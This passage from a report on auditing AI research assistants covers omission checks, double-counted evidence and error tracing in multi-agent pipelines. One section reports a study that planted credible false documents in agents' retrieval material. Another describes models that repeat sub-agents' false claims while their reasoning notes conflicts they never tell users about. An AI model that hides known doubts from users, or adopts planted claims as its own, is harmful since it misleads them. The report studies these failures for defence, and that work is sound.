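The first method uses separate steps. A model that hasn't seen the note lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then looks for each remaining fact in the note, and the program flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method puts the listing and checking into one prompt and lets the model reason. An automatic optimiser wrote that prompt, including the step of listing facts first, which nobody had suggested.

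| Method | Catch rate for notes with an omission | False-alarm rate on complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Open question, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate steps, one check per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt catches more problems than the method with separate steps, and it costs about 5 cents a note instead of 45. But it returns only a score, so someone has to reread the whole note to find the problem, while the method with separate steps identifies the missing fact.

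Most of the improvement seems to come from checking the facts one at a time. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Discrimination reached 0.79 with a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list.

Averaging the verdicts afterwards loses much of this gain, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Coverage averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In a smaller test, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. The valve auditor should likewise check each vital fact rather than set a pass mark such as 90% coverage.

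These methods are much better at confirming omissions than at ruling them out. Suppose half of a company's answers have an important omission, and the method with separate steps performs as it did on the clinical notes. An answer it flags would then have a 90% chance of having an important omission, but an answer it passes would still have a 44% chance.

Fact listing doesn't replace the other checks either. The method with separate steps did worse on added and altered statements (0.66) than all eight simple designs, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any fact from the note.

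There are also reasons to discount the results a little. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and they chose the rules for flagging a note after seeing some of the data. They built the test by listing facts from transcripts, which might favour a method that does the same. But a cruder fact-listing method with its own prompts had similar paired discrimination. A doctor who co-wrote the paper also reviewed ten notes on which the first method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the doctor agreed with the first method on all ten.

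### Facts that survive elsewhere in the text

Neither method can reliably detect that a statement of a fact was deleted if the note repeats the fact elsewhere. In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, the researchers deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement. The method with separate steps flagged none of these notes. The single prompt flagged 4, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

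A closed check fails here because the judge looks for the fact anywhere in the note, finds the second mention and correctly reports that the fact is present. About a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared more than once.

It is debatable whether these cases are omissions, because a reader of the whole note can still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the remaining mention was under a different heading. A doctor who reads only the examination findings would miss a finding that now appears only in the plan.

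The same could happen in the two-page valve report. Suppose an appendix lists Report 4410 with the remark "twelve aged valves held 40 bar", while the section on causes names hardened seals as the cause and doesn't mention the trial. The report would pass a check of the whole document, but the manager who reads only the section on causes would order the seals. Fox and colleagues propose scoring each section separately but haven't tested this. An auditor can do it by hand, checking whether each vital fact appears in the same section as the conclusion it affects.

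### From clinical notes to large collections

Omissions are probably easier to find in a clinical note than in a research assistant's answer. The note's only source is one conversation, which fits easily in a model's context window, and doctors broadly agree on what a note should contain. The valve assistant answers a new question each time from many reports, some of which conflict.

Checking more facts raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of the 24 relevant reports that the assistant read yields 30 facts, the list has 720, about 19 times the 38 for a consultation. If each group of 38 facts carried the same 2.7% risk of a false alarm, independently of the others, the method would wrongly flag about 40% of complete answers. The auditor therefore has to cut the list to the facts that are relevant to the question before checking any of them.

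Even moving from constructed notes to real ones changed the results. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission verified by a panel. With the original settings, the single prompt caught 85% of these omissions but flagged 44% of the notes in which the panel had found none. The method with separate steps caught 52% and flagged 22%. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, it caught 32% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A company would have to calibrate either method on its own documents.

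Hospital records are more like a large document collection. Lin and colleagues used records with about 580 sentences per hospital stay, spread over many notes. Checking every sentence against a summary takes a lot of computation, so they trained a small model on 3,500 past stays to predict which sentences clinicians would include in their summaries. For a new stay, the small model picks the 100 sentences most likely to be included, and a language model checks only whether the AI-written summary covers those. The amount of checking the language model does therefore doesn't grow with the length of the record.

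Two clinicians reviewed the ten most important candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had rated the importance of every sentence. Both clinicians confirmed only 2.8 per summary, compared with 0.7 when the language model had rated the sentences, so here too people disagreed about what a summary needs.

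The study measured how many of the flagged omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the method missed. It probably missed many, because the top 100 sentences contained only about half of the sentences that clinicians had included in their own summaries, according to a model's labels. A model that learns from past summaries may also learn to overlook the kinds of evidence they wrongly left out. If the company's investigators rarely cited tests in which nothing leaked, a model trained on their reports would probably rank the trial in Report 4410 low.

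### Testing whether an answer depends on a fact

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) look for omissions by changing one fact in the source, keeping the summary fixed, and measuring how much the change lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall if the summary contains the original fact and change little if the summary omits it.

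For a summary $S$ of $T$ tokens and a source $X$, the model's average log-likelihood is

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

where each term is the log-probability of the next token, given the source and the summary so far. If $X'$ is the altered source, the summary's dependence on the fact is

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

In the valve archive, an auditor might change Report 4410 so that the twelve valves leaked instead of holding. The average log-likelihood might then fall from −1.20 to −1.32 for an answer that reports the trial correctly ($\Delta = 0.12$), but only from −1.25 to −1.26 for an answer that leaves it out ($\Delta = 0.01$). A small $\Delta$ suggests an omission. Karkehabadi and colleagues average the result over up to three different changes to the fact, so it depends less on the choice of replacement.

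The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained a chosen fact. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one with it. Guessing gives 0.5. Four open models scored between 0.764 and 0.825, while the best method that only compares texts scored 0.640. When the researchers changed the wrong fact, AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.55, so the method responds to the particular fact.

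The signal also responds to wording. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward", which barely changes the meaning, affected the summary that omitted the fact more than the one that included it. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such rewording, AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624. Much of the original signal may therefore come from words shared by the summary and the source. An assistant that paraphrases heavily could appear to have omitted facts that it reported.

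The test set also has weaknesses. An automatic check found faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, though the results were similar without them. Some of the "omissions" are losses of precision, such as "a large share" of schools instead of "nearly three quarters". The sources were short extracts of at most 3,500 characters, so the results are weak evidence about an answer drawn from 24 reports.

The method also needs token probabilities. The makers of commercial assistants often don't provide these, but a separate open model can do the scoring. More importantly, someone has to choose beforehand which fact to check. An auditor who already knows about the trial in Report 4410 can read two pages and see whether they mention it. The method could save work for a company that wants to check the same few facts in thousands of answers, if the company first measures how often its assistant's paraphrases cause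 false alarms.

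## Checking how conflicting and repeated evidence was weighed

Suppose the engineer asks a new question: why have V-type valves on river-water lines leaked below 40 bar? The assistant answers:

> Five reports (2876, 3301, 3318, 3402 and 3577) name worn coating on the valve seat as the cause. Two reports (3921 and 4105) give evidence against this. Worn coating is therefore the most likely cause.

The first two sentences are true, and the cited reports support them. But four of the five reports describe the same laboratory test, so two independent sources support the coating explanation and two oppose it. Checking claims one at a time won't reveal this. Deleting the last sentence wouldn't help much, because a manager who reads "five" and "two" will probably draw the same conclusion.

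To check how the assistant weighed the evidence, an auditor groups the reports by the study they draw on and sets aside those that only mention the topic. The auditor then lists the remaining evidence for and against, writes a conclusion from that list, and compares that conclusion with the assistant's.

### Grouping reports by the study behind them

Systematic reviewers count each study once, even if several publications report it. Cochrane's handbook tells them to link all the reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. Medical trials often have registration numbers that make this easy. In the valve archive, the auditor may have to compare dates, places and measurements to match reports.

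Report 3301 is the original record of the laboratory test, in which four of six valves with worn coating leaked below 40 bar. Report 3318 summarises the test for managers, Report 3402 is a safety bulletin based on that summary, and Report 3577 repeats the result in an annual review. All four give the figure "four of six" and the same week in May 2017, but only Report 3301 mentions that the test water contained sand.

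In Report 2876, an investigator describes worn coating on a valve that leaked in 2016. The description is independent evidence because the investigator wrote it before the laboratory test. Reading the safety bulletin first might have led an investigator to blame the coating.

Sources can also be partly dependent. Four separate tests with the same faulty gauge, for example, would share some of their error. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this. If the errors in $k$ reports are normally distributed with equal variance, and any two have correlation $\rho$, the reports are worth this many independent ones:

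$$\frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

Four reports provide as much evidence as four independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), as much as 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5, and only as much as one if they are copies ($\rho = 1$). An auditor can rarely measure $\rho$, but even a moderate correlation removes much of the value of extra reports.

### How models treat repeated evidence

A model can correctly identify two reports as coming from one study and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using reports of medical trials on claims such as that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. GPT-5.5 was given a trial report and two further publications, and had to identify which of the two came from an independent trial. It answered correctly in all ten attempts on each of three claims. In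 a separate task, it had to weigh the evidence after the researchers added the later publication from the same trial. It marked this publication as independent corroboration in all five attempts on each claim.

On two further claims, the researchers showed GPT-5.5 the trial identifiers and told it to group the evidence by trial. The error fell from four in five attempts to none, and the model still gave credit to independent trials. Two small open models still made the error every time. The study covered only five claims, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

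Repetition can also make false claims more convincing. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models false claims about invented people, backed by news reports from invented outlets. These are the shares of false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
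|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but the model accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. With a note that the reports were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36% of the false claims. The valve reports are also rewrites, so they resemble this harder case. The percentages may not apply to current assistants, because all four models are small or out of date and had only the reports to work from.

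Software that compares wording won't reliably find such rewrites. Metales and colleagues' program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 600 rewrites by language models. Another test, which checked whether the later article added new names, worked well on those rewrites but recognised only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source.

Repetition can even outweigh credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals, but that repeating the less credible source could reverse this preference.

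Telling the assistant to count each source once can make its answers less accurate when later reports from a source add information. Shao and colleagues built artificial cases with two sources and three reports from each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how closely the errors within a source were related, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. With it, they used only one report per source, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in these cases, but it made the model more accurate when each source's reports were copies.

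An auditor should therefore merge only the evidence that reports share. If someone tested the same six valves again a year later, that result would belong in the same group but would still be new evidence.

### Analysis or passing mention?

The archive also contains a purchase request that refers to "the known coating problem". Its writer didn't examine a valve, so the request isn't evidence about the cause, but an assistant could easily count it as a sixth report.

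Al Kalbani and colleagues found that AI tools are bad at this distinction. The three tools had to record what each of the 102 articles meant by "Spanish plume" and what role the term played in the article. An earlier human review had classified 18 articles as discussing the plume substantially and 84 as mentioning it in passing.

| Tool | Substantial articles recognised | Passing mentions misclassified as substantial | Kappa |
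|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 18 of 18 | 66 of 84 (79%) | 0.09 |
| NotebookLM | 18 of 18 | 65 of 84 (77%) | 0.09 |
| Claude Code | 18 of 18 | 34 of 84 (40%) | 0.34 |

The perfect scores on substantial articles are less impressive than they look, because a tool that called every article substantial would also recognise all 18. Such a tool would be right in 18% of its "substantial" labels, compared with 21% for Codex. Yet all 100 of Codex's quotations were word for word, so accurate quotation doesn't show that a tool has understood what an article contributes.

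It is easier to answer consistently the narrower question of whether the writer of a report measured, tested or inspected anything that bears on the cause. The writer of the purchase request did not.

### Listing the evidence for and against

The auditor can now give each independent source one row:

| Source | Reports | Finding | Coating as the cause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, 2017 | 3301, 3318, 3402, 3577 | Four of six valves with worn coating leaked below 40 bar, in sandy water | For | No valves with sound coating for comparison |
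| Investigation, 2016 | 2876 | One leaking valve had worn coating | For | The wear may have had nothing to do with the leak |
| Inspection, 2019 | 3921 | Three leaking valves had intact coating | Against | Other valves may leak for other reasons |
| Laboratory trial, 2021 | 4105 | Eight valves without coating held 40 bar for a week | Against | The water was clean |

DeepTRACE found that research agents often present only one side of a question, so the auditor should search the archive for contrary evidence rather than rely only on what the answer includes.

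It also helps to identify what kind of disagreement the table shows, because each kind calls for a different answer. Mishra and colleagues distinguish five patterns among retrieved documents: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or results, outdated information, and misinformation. Conflicting results need a balanced summary, for example, while an outdated figure needs a correction. People can apply these categories fairly consistently. Reviewers screening questions for the benchmark agreed on the pattern 95% of the time.

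An auditor can resolve some conflicts by comparing the conditions behind each result. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) gives an example from research on AI and jobs. The consultancy McKinsey projected that generative AI could automate up to 30% of work hours by 2030, while a study of about 25,000 Danish workers found no significant change in hours or wages in the first year of using chatbots. Both can be right because they concern different periods and tools. The two laboratory results on the valves may also be compatible, since one test used sandy water and the other used clean water.

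From the table alone, the auditor might conclude that "worn coating may let V-type valves leak below 40 bar where the water carries sand, but it doesn't explain all the leaks." The assistant's conclusion is broader and gives the coating a larger role. The assistant called the coating "most likely", so it didn't present an unsettled cause as established. But it didn't mention that four reports share one test. If knowing this could change the decision about parts, the omission is a major error under the valve protocol.

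### Why counting votes misleads even when sources are independent

Treating two sources for a claim and two against it as a tie is *vote counting*. This method gives a test of eight valves the same weight as an examination of one, and it ignores how large an effect each study found.

Vote counting is most misleading when studies are small. Suppose worn coating does increase leakage, but each of ten small trials has only a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. On average, three trials will find one and seven won't, so a vote count would suggest that the coating doesn't matter. The chance that a majority of the ten find the effect is less than 5%. Adding more trials of the same size makes the wrong conclusion more likely, because with 100 trials the split will almost certainly be close to 30 against 70.

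Combining measurements can reveal an effect that a vote count misses. Suppose two independent trials each find that valves with worn coating leak 1.0 litre an hour more than valves with sound coating, with a standard error of 0.6. Each trial's 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.2, which includes zero, so a vote count records two failures to find an effect. The average of the two results is still 1.0, but its standard error is $0.6/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.42, and its interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8. Together, the trials are reasonable evidence that worn coating increases leakage.

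What a document count measures also depends on the make-up of the collection. Shafqat and colleagues gathered 1,893 documents on AI and work, of which 1,509 were news, media and blog items and only 324 were research papers. Counting documents in such a collection mostly measures press coverage.

### What reviewers' instruments ask

Medical reviewers have several instruments for judging evidence, and each works at a different level:

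| Instrument | What it judges | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| RoB 2 and ROBINS-I | One result from one study: RoB 2 for randomised trials, ROBINS-I for other studies of treatments | Could the way researchers assigned, treated or measured people, or chose which results to report, have distorted this result? |
| GRADE | All the evidence on one outcome | How certain is it, given the studies' biases, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and possible unpublished results? |
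| AMSTAR 2 | A whole review of health treatments | 16 items, such as whether the reviewers had a protocol, searched adequately and justified their exclusions |
| ROBIS | A whole review | Could bias have entered through the eligibility criteria, the search, the data collection or the synthesis? |

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems and occasionally raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

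Even without a full rating, GRADE's questions help assess the evidence about the valves. The 2017 test had no comparison group, which may have biased its results. The results are inconsistent. The evidence is indirect if the test water was sandier than the river, and imprecise because it comes from so few valves. People may be less likely to file a report when nothing leaks, a problem similar to that of unpublished trials. An engineer using GRADE's scale would probably rate the certainty low or very low.

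AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS are useful when the assistant relies on an existing review. They are less informative about the assistant's own answer, which will nearly always get the lowest AMSTAR 2 rating, "critically low", because it lacks a protocol and a justified list of exclusions. Each of these is a critical weakness, and two are enough for that rating. The final question in ROBIS is more helpful. It is whether the reviewers' interpretation dealt with the weaknesses found in the rest of the assessment. The assistant's conclusion about the coating did not deal with the weaknesses found in its case.

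### Which questions a model or an outsider can answer

Models do worse on questions with conditions than on questions about what a text explicitly reports. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with experts on a 21-item reporting checklist for studies that sort people into groups by how they change over time. Average accuracy per item ranged from about 10% to nearly 100%. One difficult item asked whether a paper reported the number of cases in each group "for all models tested". The AI models tended to find the numbers for one statistical model and answer yes, while the experts answered no if any were missing.

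The researchers then split or reworded such items and removed some of the most troublesome. On the same set of studies, agreement between GPT-5 mini and the experts rose from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.73. Part of that gain must come from dropping hard items, but clearer questions probably helped too.

Judging bias is harder than checking reporting. Van der Kuil and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people and models agreed on only 61% of overall ROBINS-I bias ratings. Experts also often disagree with each other on such ratings.

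Disagreement with a person also doesn't prove the model is wrong. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies. When judging how papers handled missing data, the two models largely agreed with each other but not with junior reviewers. The junior reviewers were generally more willing than senior experts and the models to accept what a paper's authors stated.

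Models seem least reliable when turning such judgments into a conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave models the same studies that expert reviewers had used. The models were overconfident, and all were less sceptical of weak findings than the experts were. Larger models weren't consistently better. The models tested are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

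For the valves, a model or an outsider could check whether a test had a comparison group, how many valves it included and whether the water contained sand. An engineer should decide whether that sand resembles what the river carries, and how much any difference matters.

### When an answer claims too much agreement

Al Kalbani and colleagues also had the same three tools write a synthesis of the 102 articles on ten themes. In the prompt, they instructed the tools to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions, not to turn repeated, unsupported claims into facts, and not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

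Two experts, both coauthors of the study, scored the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. One of them had led the human review that served as the benchmark. Average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 for veracity and from 2.3 to 4.2 for insight, and both experts rated every tool higher for veracity than for insight. One expert clearly preferred Claude Code, while the other saw almost no difference between the tools. The researchers think their prompt was partly responsible for the lack of insight, because it penalised unsupported statements but never rewarded interpretation.

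All three tools were more confident about where the literature agrees than the articles justified. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus" despite the instruction. Asking for areas of agreement may have encouraged this overconfidence, but users often ask such questions.

One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles do too, but the original 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. A citation check could pass this claim, and counting the articles that agree might even make it look better supported.

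Phrases such as "the reports agree" or "it is well established" are themselves claims that need evidence. To support one, the auditor needs to find several independent sources that examined the question and look for any that disagree.

### One misleading document

Grouping reports doesn't help if a single source is wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 tasks to two open-source research agents, each run with three different language models. They added documents supporting a false conclusion to the material the agents could retrieve. These documents were never on the public web. The researchers counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

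No report adopted the false conclusion without the added documents. Adding one document led an average of 54.7% of reports to adopt it, and adding two to five raised the average only slightly, to between 58% and 61%. The researchers tested Google's Gemini Deep Research separately, and it adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one added document and 54% with three.

The researchers designed the documents to look credible, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary mistake in an archive would mislead an assistant. The three language models behind the open-source agents had correctly classified the documents as misleading when asked to check them with a search tool. Like GPT-5.5 with the medical trials, they could recognise a problem in one task and still be misled by it in another.

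Two defences made one of the agents adopt the false conclusion less often, but neither reliably prevented this. Without them, the agent adopted it in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling the agent beforehand to corroborate important claims reduced this to between 37% and 57%. Having another agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%.

An auditor can check for this kind of dependence by crossing out each row of the table in turn and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. Without the 2017 laboratory test, the only remaining evidence for the coating is one worn valve. The engineer should therefore have someone repeat that test, with sound valves for comparison, before paying to recoat the rest.

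## Tracing an error to the step that made it

An auditor who finds errors in an assistant's answers knows not to trust them, but not yet what to change. Suppose the valve answer omits Report 4410, the trial in which valves with hardened seals held 40 bar. Any of four steps could have lost the report, and repairing one does nothing for the others:

| Step that lost the report | What the records contain | Repair |
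|---|---|---|
| Search | No query returned it | Make scans searchable, or add queries about tests that valves passed |
| Screening | A query returned it, and the screener rejected it | Change the screening rule |
| Note-taking | The assistant opened it, but no note mentions the trial | Change the instructions for notes |
| Final draft | A note describes the trial, but the answer doesn't | Change the writing instructions, or allow a longer answer |

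To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs every query with its results, the documents the assistant opened or rejected, the passages it extracted, and all its notes and drafts, including those it later overwrote. The auditor also needs the text each model received, because a note saved in a folder may never have reached the writing model. Munin makes about 35 language model calls per run, and saving them would take little space.

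### When the vendor supplies only the answer

Without these records, an auditor can still check claims against their sources to show that the answer is wrong, and alter a copy of the archive to find which reports the answer depends on. These methods usually don't show which step failed. For a company archive, the file server's logs may help if they record which files the assistant's account opened.

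Some commercial research agents display part of their work. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that rebuilt the sequence of plans, searches and summaries from these agents' web pages. They treat the result as a stand-in for the real process, since the vendor decides what to display. They couldn't score Grok's planning because its pages contained no planning steps.

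### Testing each agent against its own inputs

The method that Hirsch and colleagues published in August 2026 can identify the agent at fault if full logs are available. It evaluates each agent only on the basis of what that agent received. If one agent writes a wrong note and another copies it faithfully, the method attributes the error to the agent that wrote the note.

For each sentence of an agent's output, a model judge (GPT-5 mini) goes through five steps:

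1. Find every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. Identify the citations that belong to each passage.
3. Set aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
4. Identify the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is *uncited output*.
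5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence passes.

The method traces an error in the final report by first testing the sentence at the orchestrator, which assembles the report. If the sentence passes, the method tests the agent that wrote the supporting passages, and keeps working backward until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

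Take the sentence "It leaked because its seal had hardened (Report 1182)", and suppose the log contains these texts:

| Text | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's sentence | "It leaked because its seal had hardened (Report 1182)" | Passes |
| Researcher's note | "Cause of leak: hardened seal (Report 1182)" | Hallucination |
| Searcher's summary | "Seal hardening may have contributed (Report 1182)" | Not tested, because the trace has ended |

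The orchestrator's sentence is wrong, but it matches the note and keeps its citation. The error began in the note, which left out that the summary behind it was only tentative. The company should therefore fix the note-taking step, perhaps by adding a field for certainty.

If the inputs had been different, the same facts would lead to a different label, and the orchestrator would be at fault. If the note had no citation, the error would be uncited input reliance. If the note cited Report 1182 but the final sentence cited nothing, the error would be uncited output. If the orchestrator had taken the cause from a note citing the repair record, Report 1190, but cited only Report 1182, the error would be insufficient citations.

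However, the method could miss this distortion. Under one of its prompts, the judge counts a sentence as fully supported when "most information" in it has support, so it might not catch a missing "may have". The trace also stops at the first error it finds. If the orchestrator had also dropped the citation, the trace would have ended there, before reaching the faulty note. This makes errors more likely to be attributed to the last agent, so it makes sense to trace again after each repair.

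### Where three open systems went wrong

Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 questions. They sampled up to ten outputs per agent for each question, or 110 to 200 per agent in all. These are the shares with a mistake:

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting snippets from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
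| Summarising several documents at once | 62.0% | – | – |
| Planning | 22.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Steps that handle a single document made far fewer mistakes. But the number of documents may not be the only reason for the 62%, because only AI-Q has a step that summarises several documents at once, and an outside search service performs that step.

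In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes less than half as often as the researcher. This is partly because the orchestrator writes the report, while many of the researcher's mistakes never reach it. Each trace also ends early, which probably raises that share. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest concerned citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs every agent on the same small model, 95% of final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented figure to a real source.

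Some errors did come from earlier steps. In one AI-Q run, a search summary included the claim that a US Space Force office would share tracking data with civilian users, which appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim, and the orchestrator put it in the report with links to real articles. In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands. The orchestrator reduced it to a vaguer sentence, which made the invention harder to spot.

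The labels are uncertain. The method matched the human labels on 76% of 50 sentences (95% interval about 62% to 87%), all from AI-Q. The supporting passages it picked, which determine where the trace goes next, matched people's choices for 75% of the relevant sentences. If each step of a trace had an independent 75% chance of being right, a trace through three agents would be right only 42% of the time. The totals per agent are useful for deciding where to look, but a person should read the log before attributing a particular error to a step.

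Exact tracing was also difficult in other tests. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several automated methods and found them markedly less accurate at identifying the faulty step than at identifying the faulty agent. Wang and colleagues tested AI auditors on 1,000 runs of research agents. The best auditor kept a ledger of when each claim first appeared and which later steps relied on it. It found the first error in 24.1% of runs, compared with 11.3% for the same model without the ledger.

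### Two repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. They measured *citation recall*, which here means the percentage of sentences needing citations that have citations supporting them. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and to 69.6% with the instruction, while the reports' overall quality score hardly changed.

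A gain of five points could be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the first gain would be about −6 to 16 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since all versions answered the same questions, but the paper doesn't report it. The evidence that the instruction had its intended effect is stronger, because uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Other citation errors made up a larger share than before.

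The snippet repair would suit the valve assistant because its writing model would then receive the investigator's own words. It also removes some of the repeated rewriting that Belem and colleagues found can make claims sound more certain.

### Errors in the plan and evidence left unused

Because the method starts from a sentence, it can't trace an omission. The PING taxonomy, by Zhan and colleagues, covers more of the research path. They applied it to six research agents, although they could score Grok only on the last two types:

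| Type | Meaning | Valve example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P**ropagation | A later action builds on an earlier unsupported claim | After confusing the two batches, the assistant searches for more valves with "badly cured" seals | 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions |
| **I**ntent | The plan misreads or ignores part of the question | The assistant never looks for causes | 4% to 28% of the question's requirements ignored |
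| **N**oise-induced | The agent retrieves useful evidence but doesn't use it | The search returns Report 4410, but the assistant ignores it | 0.10 to 0.48, where 1 is worst |
| **G**rounding | The agent invents a claim or cites the wrong source for it | The note gives hardening as the definite cause | 22% to 32% of claims |

Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because they caused the most errors in trial runs, and made another 25 impossible to answer, so these error rates don't represent everyday use.

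The paper names propagation as a main cause of failure, even though it affected fewer than 2% of planned actions. A rare early error can do a lot of damage. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run. But an early error has more later steps to affect, so some of this pattern is expected.

Another finding bears on Report 4410. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones, though both kinds were highly relevant. An agent might therefore overlook a single trial and use a guess repeated in ten reports. However, the study counted a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, which gives large groups more chances to be counted. The preference for repeated evidence may therefore be weaker than it appears.

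### When one agent trusts another's report

An orchestrator that receives only a summary has little chance of noticing that the summary is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models summarise documents using only a sub-agent's reports. When the researchers replaced a headline claim in a report with a false one, the models repeated it in 40.1% of cases on average. When models answered questions about long documents using only such reports, they gave the false answer 94.7% of the time.

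The second figure partly reflects the set-up, since the sub-agent's report may be the model's only source of information. But the models gave the false answer almost as often (91.9%) on questions they had answered correctly without the report.

Models' answers seldom mention doubts that appear in their reasoning. In related tests with search and code tools, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result included a warning to the user. In the code runs where two Qwen models gave the wrong result, their reasoning had noted a conflict 88% to 96% of the time.

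Instructions helped only a little. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting reports lowered the share of false claims they repeated from 39.0% to 35.2%. Telling them to compare reports with their prior knowledge lowered it to 29.3%, but also lowered their accuracy with correct reports from 68.1% to 63.7%. Prior knowledge wouldn't help the valve assistant because no model was trained on Report 1182, so the orchestrator needs access to the report itself.

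### Is a record for every claim worth the cost?

A log of actions can show that the assistant opened Reports 1182 and 3067, but not how it derived the curing claim from them. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a record for each claim in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. It would store the source passages, the reasoning steps and the claim, joined by labelled links such as "supports" or "contradicts". For the curing claim, the record would show that no passage links the seal delivery to the leaking valve.

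The paper also proposes four measures: the share of claims that someone can trace to a source, the share of citations that support their claim, the share of conflicts between sources that the answer discloses, and the minutes an expert needs to check a claim. The third is hard to calculate because someone first has to find all the conflicts. The paper argues that such records would save more time in checking than they take to produce, but it doesn't measure this.

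In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could find false claims with and without saved records, though in data analysis rather than document research. Their system saves each question, result and version of its code in linked records. They altered 25 of 50 claims from one of its projects to make them false, then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered claims. The model's F1 score was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67.

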